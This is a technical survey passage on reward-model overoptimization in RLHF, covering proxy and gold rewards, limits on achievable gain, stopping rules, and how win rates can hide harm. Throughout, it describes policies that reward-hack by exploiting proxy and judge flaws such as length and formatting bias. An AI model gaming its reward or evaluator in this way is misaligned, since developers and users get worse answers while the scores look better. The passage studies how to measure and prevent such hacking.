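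### Errors shared by the proxy and the gold model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that using a small proxy with a large gold model simulates a large reward model imitating people. The simulation reproduces imitation errors, but the proxy also learns the gold model's own mistakes from its labels, and comparing the two models cannot reveal the mistakes they share.

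If true quality, the gold model's error and the proxy's additional error in the noise example are independent and have equal variance, selecting with the proxy achieves 82% of the gain in gold score that selecting with the gold model would. It achieves only 58% of the gain in true quality that selecting the truly best answers would.

Shared errors can also hide harm. One proxy in the previous section tended to overrate bad answers, and best-of-1,000 sampling with it lowered quality by 1.15. If a laboratory used that proxy as its gold reward model and a second proxy copied it perfectly, the measured regret and harm would both be zero, but true quality would still fall by 1.15.

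Researchers often check gold models against another model instead of against people. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o in place of people even in the experiment meant to be realistic.

A gold reward model is easier to check in mathematics, because answers are right or wrong. Kim and colleagues measured overoptimization both with a gold model and with correct answers. For one of their two policies, the 16 accuracy tests predicted both measures almost equally well. For the other, every test predicted the measure based on correct answers better, by up to 11 percentage points of explained variation. The gold model was a reasonable guide to which proxies were worse than others. But this does not show that it detects harm reliably, because the correlations would be the same if it overrated every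 optimized policy by the same amount.

In the story-writing experiment, the gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues point out that this does not show that it agrees with people about stories from optimized policies. The gold judge and all the proxies also came from the Qwen3 model family, and the proxies learned from the gold judge's labels.

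They therefore used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies from the two kinds of judge in two settings. On the usual Elo scale, the gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% for the policies trained by the direct judges. Their actual win rates were 43% (17 of 40) and 63% (25 of 40). This suggests that some of the gold judge's preference for those policies may not carry over to other judges. It does not show that the gold judge was wrong, because the samples are small and the gold ratings have wide margins of error. Both judges could also differ from people.

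Another fault is repetition. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others start the same way, but a user who asked for several would soon notice.

The language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution. With a KL penalty, the median gold reward over five runs was 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Given that spread, even the worst run was at most about 0.3 below the starting model, compared with a loss of 7.21 without regularization. But GPT-4o-mini preferred one run's answers to the starting model's only 12% of the time, and Laidlaw and colleagues classify that run as reward hacking. Either the gold model's scores didn't reflect most of the damage, or nearly every answer became slightly worse, which would produce both a low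 win rate and a small average loss.

A gold score can also be correct but incomplete. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies in simulation and measured task success and a specific type of failure directly from the simulator's state. Both increased during training. An experimenter who used task success as the gold reward would record a gain and no harm, even though that type of failure was becoming more common.

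Human raters could check the main conclusions without rating every checkpoint. They could compare the final policy's answers with the reference policy's to test for harm, and with the gold-trained policy's to test whether the measured regret corresponds to answers people prefer. If people did not prefer the gold-trained policy's answers, the regret would be a product of the gold model's errors, and lower regret would not mean better answers.

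## How much of the regret no method could have removed

A gold-trained policy learns from the gold reward itself, whereas a proxy-trained policy has to rely on a limited number of comparisons. Part of the regret between them is therefore no fault of the method. How large a part depends on what the developer can change. Regret has four layers, each with its own remedy:

- Budget layer: the best gold reward possible at a larger divergence budget, minus the best possible at the actual budget. A larger budget removes it.
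- Data layer: the best possible at the actual budget, minus the best that any policy could earn from the available comparisons. More feedback removes it.
- Method layer: the best that any policy could earn from those comparisons, minus the peak of the run. Better use of the same data removes it.
- Stopping layer: the decline from the peak. Stopping in time removes it.

The layers add up to the regret against a gold-trained policy with the larger budget. (The proxy with purely random errors had no stopping layer, because its gold reward never fell.) "Unavoidable" has a definite meaning only once the developer has fixed the budget, the data and the kinds of policy to consider. For example, the data layer is unavoidable only for a team that can't collect more feedback.

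Every developer can avoid harm by keeping the reference policy, which needs no data and uses none of the divergence budget. The unavoidable part of the regret is therefore at most the achievable gain.

### A ceiling on what the data can support

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from a simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. Developers collect M comparisons between pairs of responses, choosing the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards or of future prompts. The reference policy picks relevant responses without regard to reward. Any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference policy then satisfies

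gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit holds for both noisy and error-free labels. It also applies to every method of using the labels, whereas lower bounds on the regret of best-of-n apply only to that method.

The proof treats K and M separately. The half about K uses a standard inequality: a policy within K nats of another can raise the average of any quantity f to at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, for any positive t. For normal rewards the logarithm is t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

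gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The half about M depends on how many responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. Even given the exact gold reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best relevant one. For any t, e^(t × highest reward) is at most the sum of e^(t × reward) over all the candidates. This leads to the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The 1 accounts for the option of choosing a response outside the data.

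### The layers in numbers

With σ = 1, K = 8, p = 0.001 and M = 10,000, the divergence budget allows a gain of at most √16 = 4, but the data limit it to √(2 log 21) ≈ 2.47. Best-of-n uses 8 nats at about n = 8,100, and selecting on the gold reward would then gain about 3.80. Against that benchmark, any policy that relies on the comparisons has a regret of at least 1.33, however good the method. A policy that reached the data limit would still be 2.47 standard deviations better than the reference policy, so none of this regret is harm.

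The table adds a run that peaks at 0.50 and ends at 0.20, and a more generous benchmark of 12 nats.

| Level | Gold gain | Layer above it | Size of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on gold, 12 nats | 4.70 | | |
| Selection on gold, 8 nats | 3.80 | Budget | 0.90 |
| Ceiling with 10,000 comparisons | 2.47 | Data | At least 1.33 |
| Peak of the run | 0.50 | Method | At most 1.97 |
| End of the run | 0.20 | Stopping | 0.30 |

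The budget layer of 0.90 is the gain from the extra 4 nats for someone who can select on the gold reward. A developer with only these comparisons gains nothing from the extra nats, because the ceiling stays at 2.47 for any K above 3.04. Doubling the comparisons would raise the ceiling to 2.73, and collecting ten times as many would raise it to 3.26.

The method layer may be far smaller than 1.97. About 20 compared responses are relevant to each prompt, and the best of them averages about 1.85, not 2.47. Comparisons also provide much less information than exact rewards. If the developers compared 10,000 separate pairs, each response took part in only one comparison, and a winner is on average 0.56 above the mean. No policy could gain more than that from those data. A better method could then have improved on the run that peaked at 0.50 by at most 0.06, and the data layer would be 3.24. The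 formula gives only a minimum for the unavoidable regret, so the regret below the ceiling should not all be attributed to the method.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some policies come within a constant factor of the ceiling. These policies compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives the full ranking of that set. The proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, but its value in the example is 0.14, and raising it to 4 would require 8 million comparisons. The guarantee is also weak for finite amounts of data because its constant is at most 0.094, compared with √2 in the ceiling, although the two bounds come within a factor of √2 of each other as K and M grow with p fixed.

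### Testing the formula on reward models

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and divided them into 300 separate pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then measured each proxy's peak gold gain on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the sampled responses by an exponential function of proxy reward.

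The peak gain grew much more slowly than the amount of training data, M. It was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √log M. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation across ten training sizes with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, growth in proportion to √M explained 80% of the variation, and growth in proportion to M explained only 57%.

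The evidence for the square root is weaker. A plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, against 99.2% for its square root, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm did slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but the two forms are almost the same curve over this range of M, since a linear function of one explains about 99.8% of the variation in the other. The fit also leaves the starting level and slope free, so it tests the formula's shape, not the height of the ceiling.

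The experiment also doesn't match the model that produced the formula. With separate pairs and independent rewards, the gain would level off instead of growing like √log M, and it could never exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs the developers compared. The new prompts also had new responses, and if rewards were independent, the comparisons would have provided no information about them. The proxies must have learned features that good responses share, which the model allows for only through p. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts, but nobody can count it directly.

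### What happens when the assumptions fail

If responses share features, one comparison provides information about many responses. In the extreme, the gold reward might depend only on whether an answer cites a source. A few comparisons could reveal this, and a proxy could then select as well as the gold reward does. The data layer would be close to zero, even though its value under the formula is at least 1.33. The ceiling therefore need not limit a real reward model, unless developers have an independent reason to trust the value of p.

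The gold scores were not quite normal either. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions had longer tails on the low side, so selecting on gold would probably gain less than 3.80 standard deviations. The difference is much larger for right-or-wrong answers. If half the reference policy's answers are correct, perfect selection gains one standard deviation and needs only 0.69 nats. The formula still gives a valid upper limit, but at a budget of 8 nats that limit is 4 standard deviations, which no policy can achieve.

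Developers can also choose comparisons in light of what they have already learned. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on preferences simulated by a larger reward model. Their offline method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. Their most efficient method updated the policy and reward model after every 64 comparisons and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the offline method with 200,000. The offline method even had some help, because the researchers used separate test prompts to pick its best checkpoint. (Their widely quotable figure of a thousandfold saving is an extrapolation to a million comparisons.)

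The saving need not come from choosing pairs cleverly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that selecting pairs actively matches or beats earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection at equal budgets, with candidates from the current policy, and finds random selection hard to beat. Fresh responses from an improving policy may account for much of the benefit, but they have a limit too. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) discusses a worst case in which the starting policy is unlikely to produce the best response even once, so neither kind of learner gets feedback on it.

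### When ignorance causes harm

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, optimizing a proxy unrelated to the gold reward amounts to picking a relevant response at random. This earns as much on average as the reference policy, so harm is zero and regret equals the achievable gain.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar selection model and reaches a much more pessimistic result. The agent knows its environment fully and chooses the policy that maximizes a proxy over outcomes. The model has two levels of value, similar to those in the paper's definition of catastrophic performance. V₀ is the best expected value of a policy chosen without any information, and V̄ is the best expected value from optimizing a reward chosen without any information. The paper assumes that V̄ is far below V₀. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies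 still, whereas a highly capable robot maximizing an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit that reward.

The two papers reach opposite conclusions because they assume different starting levels. Aouad and colleagues set the starting level at the average of what an ignorant optimizer would select, while Marklund and colleagues set it far above that average. Best-of-n is closer to the first assumption, since it returns only answers that the reference policy wrote. Reinforcement learning with a loose penalty can reach text that the reference policy would almost never produce, where an arbitrary choice is likely to be worse than an ordinary answer. In that case, a shortage of data causes harm unless the developer also limits the optimization.

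Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information would make an unlimited optimizer safe. If V† is the lowest acceptable value, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best uninformed reward, and a is the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over environments, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

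bits of information about the true reward. The KL divergence here is between two coin flips with those probabilities of heads. The factor 1/a arises because a chosen safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

For V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁶, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the formula to give even one terabyte per outcome. The claim that safety needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on accepting numbers of that kind.

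The share of the regret that no method could have removed also depends on how far the proxy generalizes. The formula assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, as Aouad and colleagues do for responses. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes with equal reward and argue that 1/a stays as large, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome's attainability is instead independent, a group of 1,000 outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, has a 63% chance of containing at least one that is, and 1/a falls from 1,000 to about 1.6.

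Even in their model, harm is avoidable. They prove that, under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information some combination of proxy and optimization strength beats V₀. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, guarantees that a safe and useful setting exists but does not identify it. They also suggest continuing to learn preferences while the agent acts, instead of fixing the reward in advance.

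### Whether anyone can know the peak

The developer usually sees only the proxy reward during training, so the stopping layer may be hard to remove even though it seems the easiest. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find each peak, so this layer is zero in their experiment.

Their theory describes a proxy that needs no stopping rule because it scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. For any policy based on those data, expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward. A larger budget can only raise the highest attainable proxy reward, so on average the gold reward never falls. A decline in gold reward in this model is therefore a sign that the proxy uses its data badly. But building such a proxy requires correct assumptions about how gold rewards vary, and ordinary reward models have no such guarantee.

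With an ordinary proxy, a developer can't tell from proxy scores alone where the gold reward peaks. In Wahi's model with five possible answers, the proxy overrates the two rare answers, and the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at n = 8. If those two answers were as good as their scores, the proxy scores would be unchanged, but the gold reward would keep rising with n. No rule that uses only proxy scores can stop at the right point in both cases, so the developer needs either an assumption about the gold reward or some measurements of it.

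One could assume the formula's own limit, which suggests a divergence budget of about log(1 + 2pM). In the example, that is 3.0 nats, or best-of-56. If p is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the budget could be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.3 nats, or from best-of-7 to about best-of-540.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping rule that assumes a limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, treated as directions in which to change the policy. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. For a limit of 30 degrees, that threshold is half the size. In the paper's small artificial problems, the rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Fewer than a fifth of the cases showed any decline without the rule,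 so the rule may well add more regret by stopping early than it removes by preventing declines.

Measuring the gold reward is more promising, and for best-of-n a single batch of measurements is enough. Khalaf and colleagues collect proxy and gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's answers, then solve for the n at which the gold reward stops rising. This works because best-of-n only changes how often each of those answers appears. If the curve turns more than once, a solution could still be a low point. Reinforcement learning produces new answers, so developers have to keep measuring the gold reward.

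*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that ends training after two successive falls in a held-out evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. The rule stopped 99% of the runs that were reward hacking and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in training loss stopped 38% of the hacking runs and 25% of the healthy ones. The task is fairly easy in the simulation because healthy runs keep improving and hacking runs clearly decline. If a run's score had levelled off, noise alone would produce two successive falls within six evaluations about half the time. Stopping such a run loses no gold reward, but the rule could also stop a slowly improving run too soon.

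Small evaluations make this worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a search agent that answered 66.7% of trivia questions correctly on a test of about 36 questions but 55.6% on a test of 500. Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 16.3 percentage points for the smaller test and 4.4 for the larger one.

Some methods avoid held-out evaluation. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by their training reward on the questions about which the model is most uncertain, and reports results as good as those of validation. This can work if the reward is reliable on those questions, but not if the policy exploits it there too. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training. GPT-4 judged the resulting models better than those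 trained with a KL penalty. Such a detector relies on hacked answers looking unusual in a way it can detect.

Developers don't need to find the peak exactly, because the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are fairly flat near it. If they save a checkpoint each time the divergence doubles, one checkpoint will be within a factor of √2 of the peak and keep at least 96% of the peak's gain. Eight checkpoints cover the range from 0.1 to 12.8 nats. Rating 500 answers from each would take 4,000 gold ratings, fewer than half the number of comparisons in the worked example.

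## Win rates and what they hide

Experimenters without a numerical gold reward usually ask a judge, either a person or a language model, which of two answers is better. They then report the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's answer, counting ties as half. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write the win rate of a policy π against a comparator q as

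win rate = P[r(y) > r(y′)] + ½ P[r(y) = r(y′)],

where y is an answer from π, y′ is an independent answer from q to the same prompt, and r is the true reward. The formula uses r only to decide which answer is better, so doubling every reward leaves the win rate unchanged.

Win rates suit preference data. Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true reward exists when people have only said which of two answers they prefer. However, a win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is.

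### What 50% means

The reference policy has a win rate of exactly 50% against itself, because each side is equally likely to produce the better answer. A win rate below 50% against the reference policy therefore means that the optimized policy's answers are worse more often than they are better. Harm measured by this frequency can differ from harm measured by mean gold reward.

A 50% win rate means parity with the starting model only when the starting model is the comparator. Suppose the comparator is instead a set of human answers, and a policy's win rate peaks at 40% and ends at 35%. If the starting model's win rate was 30%, the policy has fallen 5 points from its peak but is still 5 points above its start. If the starting model's win rate was 38%, the policy has ended 3 points below its start. The peak and final win rates show only the decline from the peak.

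Knowing the starting model's win rate helps, but an optimized policy can exceed that rate and still be worse on average than the starting model. Suppose the starting model's answers all have a quality of 5 and a stronger model's answers all have a quality of 8. Optimization produces a policy whose answers have a quality of 9 on 20% of prompts and 3 on the rest. The win rate against the stronger model rises from 0% to 20%, but the new policy loses to the starting model on 80% of prompts, and mean quality falls from 5 to 4.2. The drop from 5 to 3 doesn't affect the win rate against the stronger model because both scores are below 8.

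### When the win rate and the mean disagree

Even when the comparator is the starting model, the win rate can be above 50% while mean reward falls, or below 50% while mean reward rises. Suppose optimization makes answers slightly better (+0.1) on 90% of prompts and much worse (−3) on the other 10%. The win rate is 90%, but the mean change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.21, which is harm. If answers instead become much better (+2) on 40% of prompts and slightly worse (−0.1) on 60%, the win rate is only 40%, but the mean rises by 0.74.

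Both examples assume a judge who notices a difference of 0.1 every time, which real judges often can't do. The table adds a judge who calls such small differences ties and another who follows the standard model of preferences, choosing the new answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ) when it is better by Δ.

| Change in gold reward | Mean change | Win rate, perfect judge | Win rate, small differences tied | Win rate, standard model |
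|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 on 90%, −3 on 10% | −0.21 | 90% | 45% | 48% |
| +2 on 40%, −0.1 on 60% | +0.74 | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| +1 on 90%, −12 on 10% | −0.30 | 90% | 90% | 66% |

The first two conflicts disappear with less discerning judges, because tiny differences no longer count as full wins or losses. The third remains because a loss of 12, like a loss of 3, can make the policy lose at most one comparison. The verdicts of such judges therefore can't reflect that some answers have become disastrous.

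The mean also has a weakness, because it depends on the spacing of the gold scores. If the gold model had scored the bad answers in the first example at −0.8 instead of −3, the mean change would have been +0.01. A developer who trusts the order of the gold scores but not their size has some reason to prefer the win rate. When a few answers could do serious damage, the mean is more informative, provided the gold model scores those answers low enough.

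### Saturation

The win rate can't exceed 100%, and best-of-n gets close to that limit quickly as n grows. Best-of-n chooses from n draws from the reference policy, and the comparator's answer is one more draw from the same policy. With a perfect proxy and no ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The comparator therefore has the best answer with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1).

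Increasing n from 10 to 100 raises the win rate against the reference policy from 90.9% to 99.0%, a gain of 8 points. If gold rewards are normally distributed, the mean gain over the same range rises from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations, an increase of more than 60%. Sriraman and Block show that the two measures differ because the win rate is the policy's average percentile among the reference policy's answers. An answer at the 99th percentile can gain only one more point, however much better the best answers are.

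Saturation can even reverse a trend in regret. The noise example from earlier, in which the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error of equal variance, gives these figures:

| Draws | Win rate, perfect proxy | Win rate, noisy proxy | Regret in win rate | Regret in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 80% | 11 points | 0.45 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 92% | 7 points | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points | 0.95 |

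The noisy proxy seems to catch up with the perfect one in win rate as n grows, but it falls further behind in mean reward. The policies are the same in both columns, so an experimenter could report either that more sampling makes up for a noisy proxy or that it increases the reward lost to noise.

A stronger comparator moves the problem to the other end of the scale. Policies much worse than the comparator will all have win rates near zero, so large differences between them will look small.

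### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment methods train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first training a reward model, so there is no separate proxy score to plot against a gold score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used win rates to test whether these methods also overoptimize.

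The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven strengths of the KL divergence constraint. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries written by people, and used the win rate in place of the gold reward.

As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with loose limits did best after only about a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to the fall than the other two methods, and the smallest model was more prone to it than the larger ones.

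Rafailov and colleagues then fitted d(a − b log d), the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, essentially the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so these data hardly distinguish between the two formulas.

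The refitted curve also doesn't show where harm begins. Zero was the starting level on Gao and colleagues' gold scale, but a win rate of zero against human summaries means losing every comparison. The printed formula has no constant term, so it gives a win rate of zero when d is zero, although a model already trained on good summaries would surely win some comparisons.

Most of the paper's claims concern decline: the hump shape, the early peaks and the advantage of IPO. Showing harm would require the starting model's win rate against the same human summaries, which the text does not give. The strongest hint of harm is that the smallest model showed signs of overoptimization "almost immediately". If its win rate peaked barely above where it started, even a modest fall would have taken it below the starting level. But with 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about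 6 points, so a single modest fall could be noise.

### Best-of-n under two kinds of regret

Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about best-of-n, mostly because one measures regret in mean reward and the other in win rate. Both study methods that draw answers from the reference policy and choose among them with a proxy, and both measure regret against a benchmark policy.

Huang and colleagues use mean reward. They measure the proxy's error by ε, its root-mean-square difference from the true reward on the reference policy's answers. Their coverage number C is the average, over the benchmark's answers, of each answer's probability under the benchmark divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the benchmark always gives one answer that the reference policy gives 2% of the time, C is 50. In the worst case, any method's regret is at least about √C × ε/4.

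For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, their upper limit on regret is roughly

C/n + √n × ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms. More draws make it likelier that the sample contains a good answer, which shrinks the first term. They also make it likelier that the sample contains an answer the proxy badly overrates, which increases the second.

The √n comes from errors concentrated on rare answers. Suppose the proxy overrates a rare set of answers, 1/n of the reference policy's output, by √n × ε and scores the rest correctly. The average squared error is then (1/n) × nε² = ε², as assumed. But n draws include at least one of these rare answers about 63% of the time, and if the proxy scores them highest, best-of-n will select one. With ε = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the error on these answers is 0.1, a hundred times ε.

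Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no n does better. The lower limit for any method is of order ε. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.001 gives a regret of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 at the limit, so best-of-n can be far from optimal. Their own method reaches order ε by penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of each answer's relative change in probability. The penalty limits how strongly the policy can favor a rare answer. In effect, the method picks answers with a probability proportional to how far their proxy score exceeds a threshold.

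Sriraman and Block change three measures. They measure performance by win rate against the reference policy. They measure the proxy's error by the share of answer pairs from the reference policy that the proxy and the true reward rank differently, with a pair counting as half if only one of them scores it as a tie. They measure the benchmark's distance from the reference policy by how much of its probability exceeds M times the reference policy's probability, for a chosen M. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

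| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Mean true reward | Win rate against the reference policy |
| Proxy error | Average squared difference | Share of pairs ranked differently |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in the worst case | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Chi-squared method | Optimal up to constants | Can be far worse than a simpler rival |
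| Best-of-n with very large n | Regret can grow | Regret can grow |

The results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's answers are worth between 0 and 1, and the remaining 1% are worth 100. A policy that always gives the best answer from the first group has a win rate of 99%. A policy that always gives an answer worth 100 has a win rate of 99.5%, since it ties with the reference policy 1% of the time and a tie counts as half a win. The regret of the first policy against the second is half a percentage point in win rate and 99 in mean reward. According to Sriraman and Block, earlier lower bounds for mean reward rely on rare, valuable answers of this kind, which barely affect the win rate.

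They also prove that their favorable result cannot extend to mean reward. If rewards have no upper limit, any method can have arbitrarily large regret in mean reward even when the proxy misranks almost no pairs. In the proof, they give a group of answers the same top proxy score, so the method can't tell them apart, and make the ones it picks most often worthless. Multiplying the value of the others then increases the regret without changing the ranking.

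A proxy can have a low squared error and still misrank many pairs, or the reverse. Doubling a perfect proxy's scores creates a squared error but misranks no pairs. If many answers are nearly equal in quality, tiny errors can misrank many pairs while the squared error stays close to zero. The more realistic assumption, a small squared error or a low rate of misranking, depends on the proxy. Reward models learn from comparisons, which favors the pairwise measure, but a low rate of misranking is only weak evidence that the errors avoid high-stakes answers.

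The two verdicts coincide when answers are simply right or wrong. If the reference policy is right with probability p₀ and the optimized policy with probability p, then

win rate = ½ + (p − p₀)/2.

Each percentage point of accuracy adds half a point of win rate, and a 50% win rate is the exact boundary of harm whether we measure harm by accuracy or by win rate. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n is close to optimal in this setting too. Their main experiments all used questions with right or wrong answers, so they could hardly reveal the theoretical disadvantage of best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

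Those experiments did show harm from choosing n badly. With 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model, OASST, accuracy on grade-school mathematics ended 5.6% below the reference policy's in relative terms. By the formula above, the win rate would have been no lower than about 47%, which looks milder than the loss of accuracy. The measured loss on mathematics and chemistry questions was also 5.6%, but the reported uncertainty was almost as large.

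### Hacking at large n under both measures

Neither paper removes reward hacking from best-of-n. The harmful term grows with √n in Huang and colleagues' bound, and with n times the share of misranked pairs in Sriraman and Block's.

Suppose, for example, that one answer in 1,000 is worse than all the others but gets the highest proxy score, and that the proxy ranks the others perfectly. The proxy then misranks only 0.2% of pairs. The win rate of best-of-n rises to about 94% at n = 31, then falls, and drops below 50% at about n = 690, after which there is harm by frequency as well as regret.

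Harm in mean reward can begin much sooner. Best-of-100 still has a win rate of about 90%, although it returns the worst kind of answer on nearly one prompt in ten. If the other answers' gold rewards are normally distributed and each bad answer lies 30 standard deviations below their average, mean reward has already fallen by about 0.56 standard deviations. A developer who tracked only the win rate would see a slight decline from a high peak.

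Sriraman and Block compare the chi-squared method with their own variant of best-of-n, which picks at random from the answers with the highest proxy scores. They prove that, for any factor, there is a case where the chi-squared method's regret in win rate exceeds the variant's by that factor, even with the best setting for each. The proof doesn't show how often such cases arise. One likely reason is that the chi-squared method uses the size of the proxy scores, while best-of-n uses only their order, so stretching the gaps between high scores changes only what the chi-squared method selects.

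The guarantee for best-of-n is also weaker when the win rate uses another comparator, such as a strong commercial model. Sriraman and Block extend their result to comparators that give any answer at most L times the probability the reference policy gives it, but the proxy-error term is then multiplied by L. If a comparator makes each word of a 200-word answer 1.1 times as probable, L is already about 190 million, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

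### Judges who favor length

A perfect judge would give the reference policy a 50% win rate against any policy of equal quality, but real judges can shift that rate. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five language models to compare pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Adding half of that score to 50% gives the win rate that padding alone would produce.

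| Judge | Bias towards length | Win rate from padding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% |

With only 50 such pairs, the last two figures could easily differ from 50% by chance, but the first two are much too large for that. Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. The strongest preference, +0.76, corresponds to a win rate of 88%. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

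Some model judges also favor longer answers more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by about 10 and 11 points more than people did, though two smaller models favored them slightly less than people did. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, includes 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with people. In 248 of these (59%), GPT-4o chose a longer answer over the concise one that people preferred.

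The main contrary evidence comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Llama 3.3 70B, the most length-biased judge in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001.

Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from a standard benchmark, where answers of different lengths may also differ in quality, whereas Soumik held quality fixed and varied length. Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from a single set of judging instructions and may not hold for others. Soumik's controlled pairs are more relevant to experiments on reward hacking. Optimization favors whatever raises the score, so a weakness that rarely matters among ordinary answers can matter a great deal among optimized ones.

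Even a moderate bias toward longer answers in the judge can hide harm. Suppose an optimized policy writes longer answers that are better than the starting model's on 40% of prompts and worse on 60%. If the judge picks the longer answer in a share s of comparisons and judges the rest correctly, the reported win rate is s + (1 − s) × 40%, which exceeds 50% when s is above one sixth.

Correcting win rates for length can also change the ranking of training methods. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of DPO that penalizes length. It had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO after the correction, but a lower one without it over part of the range of divergence. The length penalty didn't prevent overoptimization, so length was not the only thing the models were exploiting.

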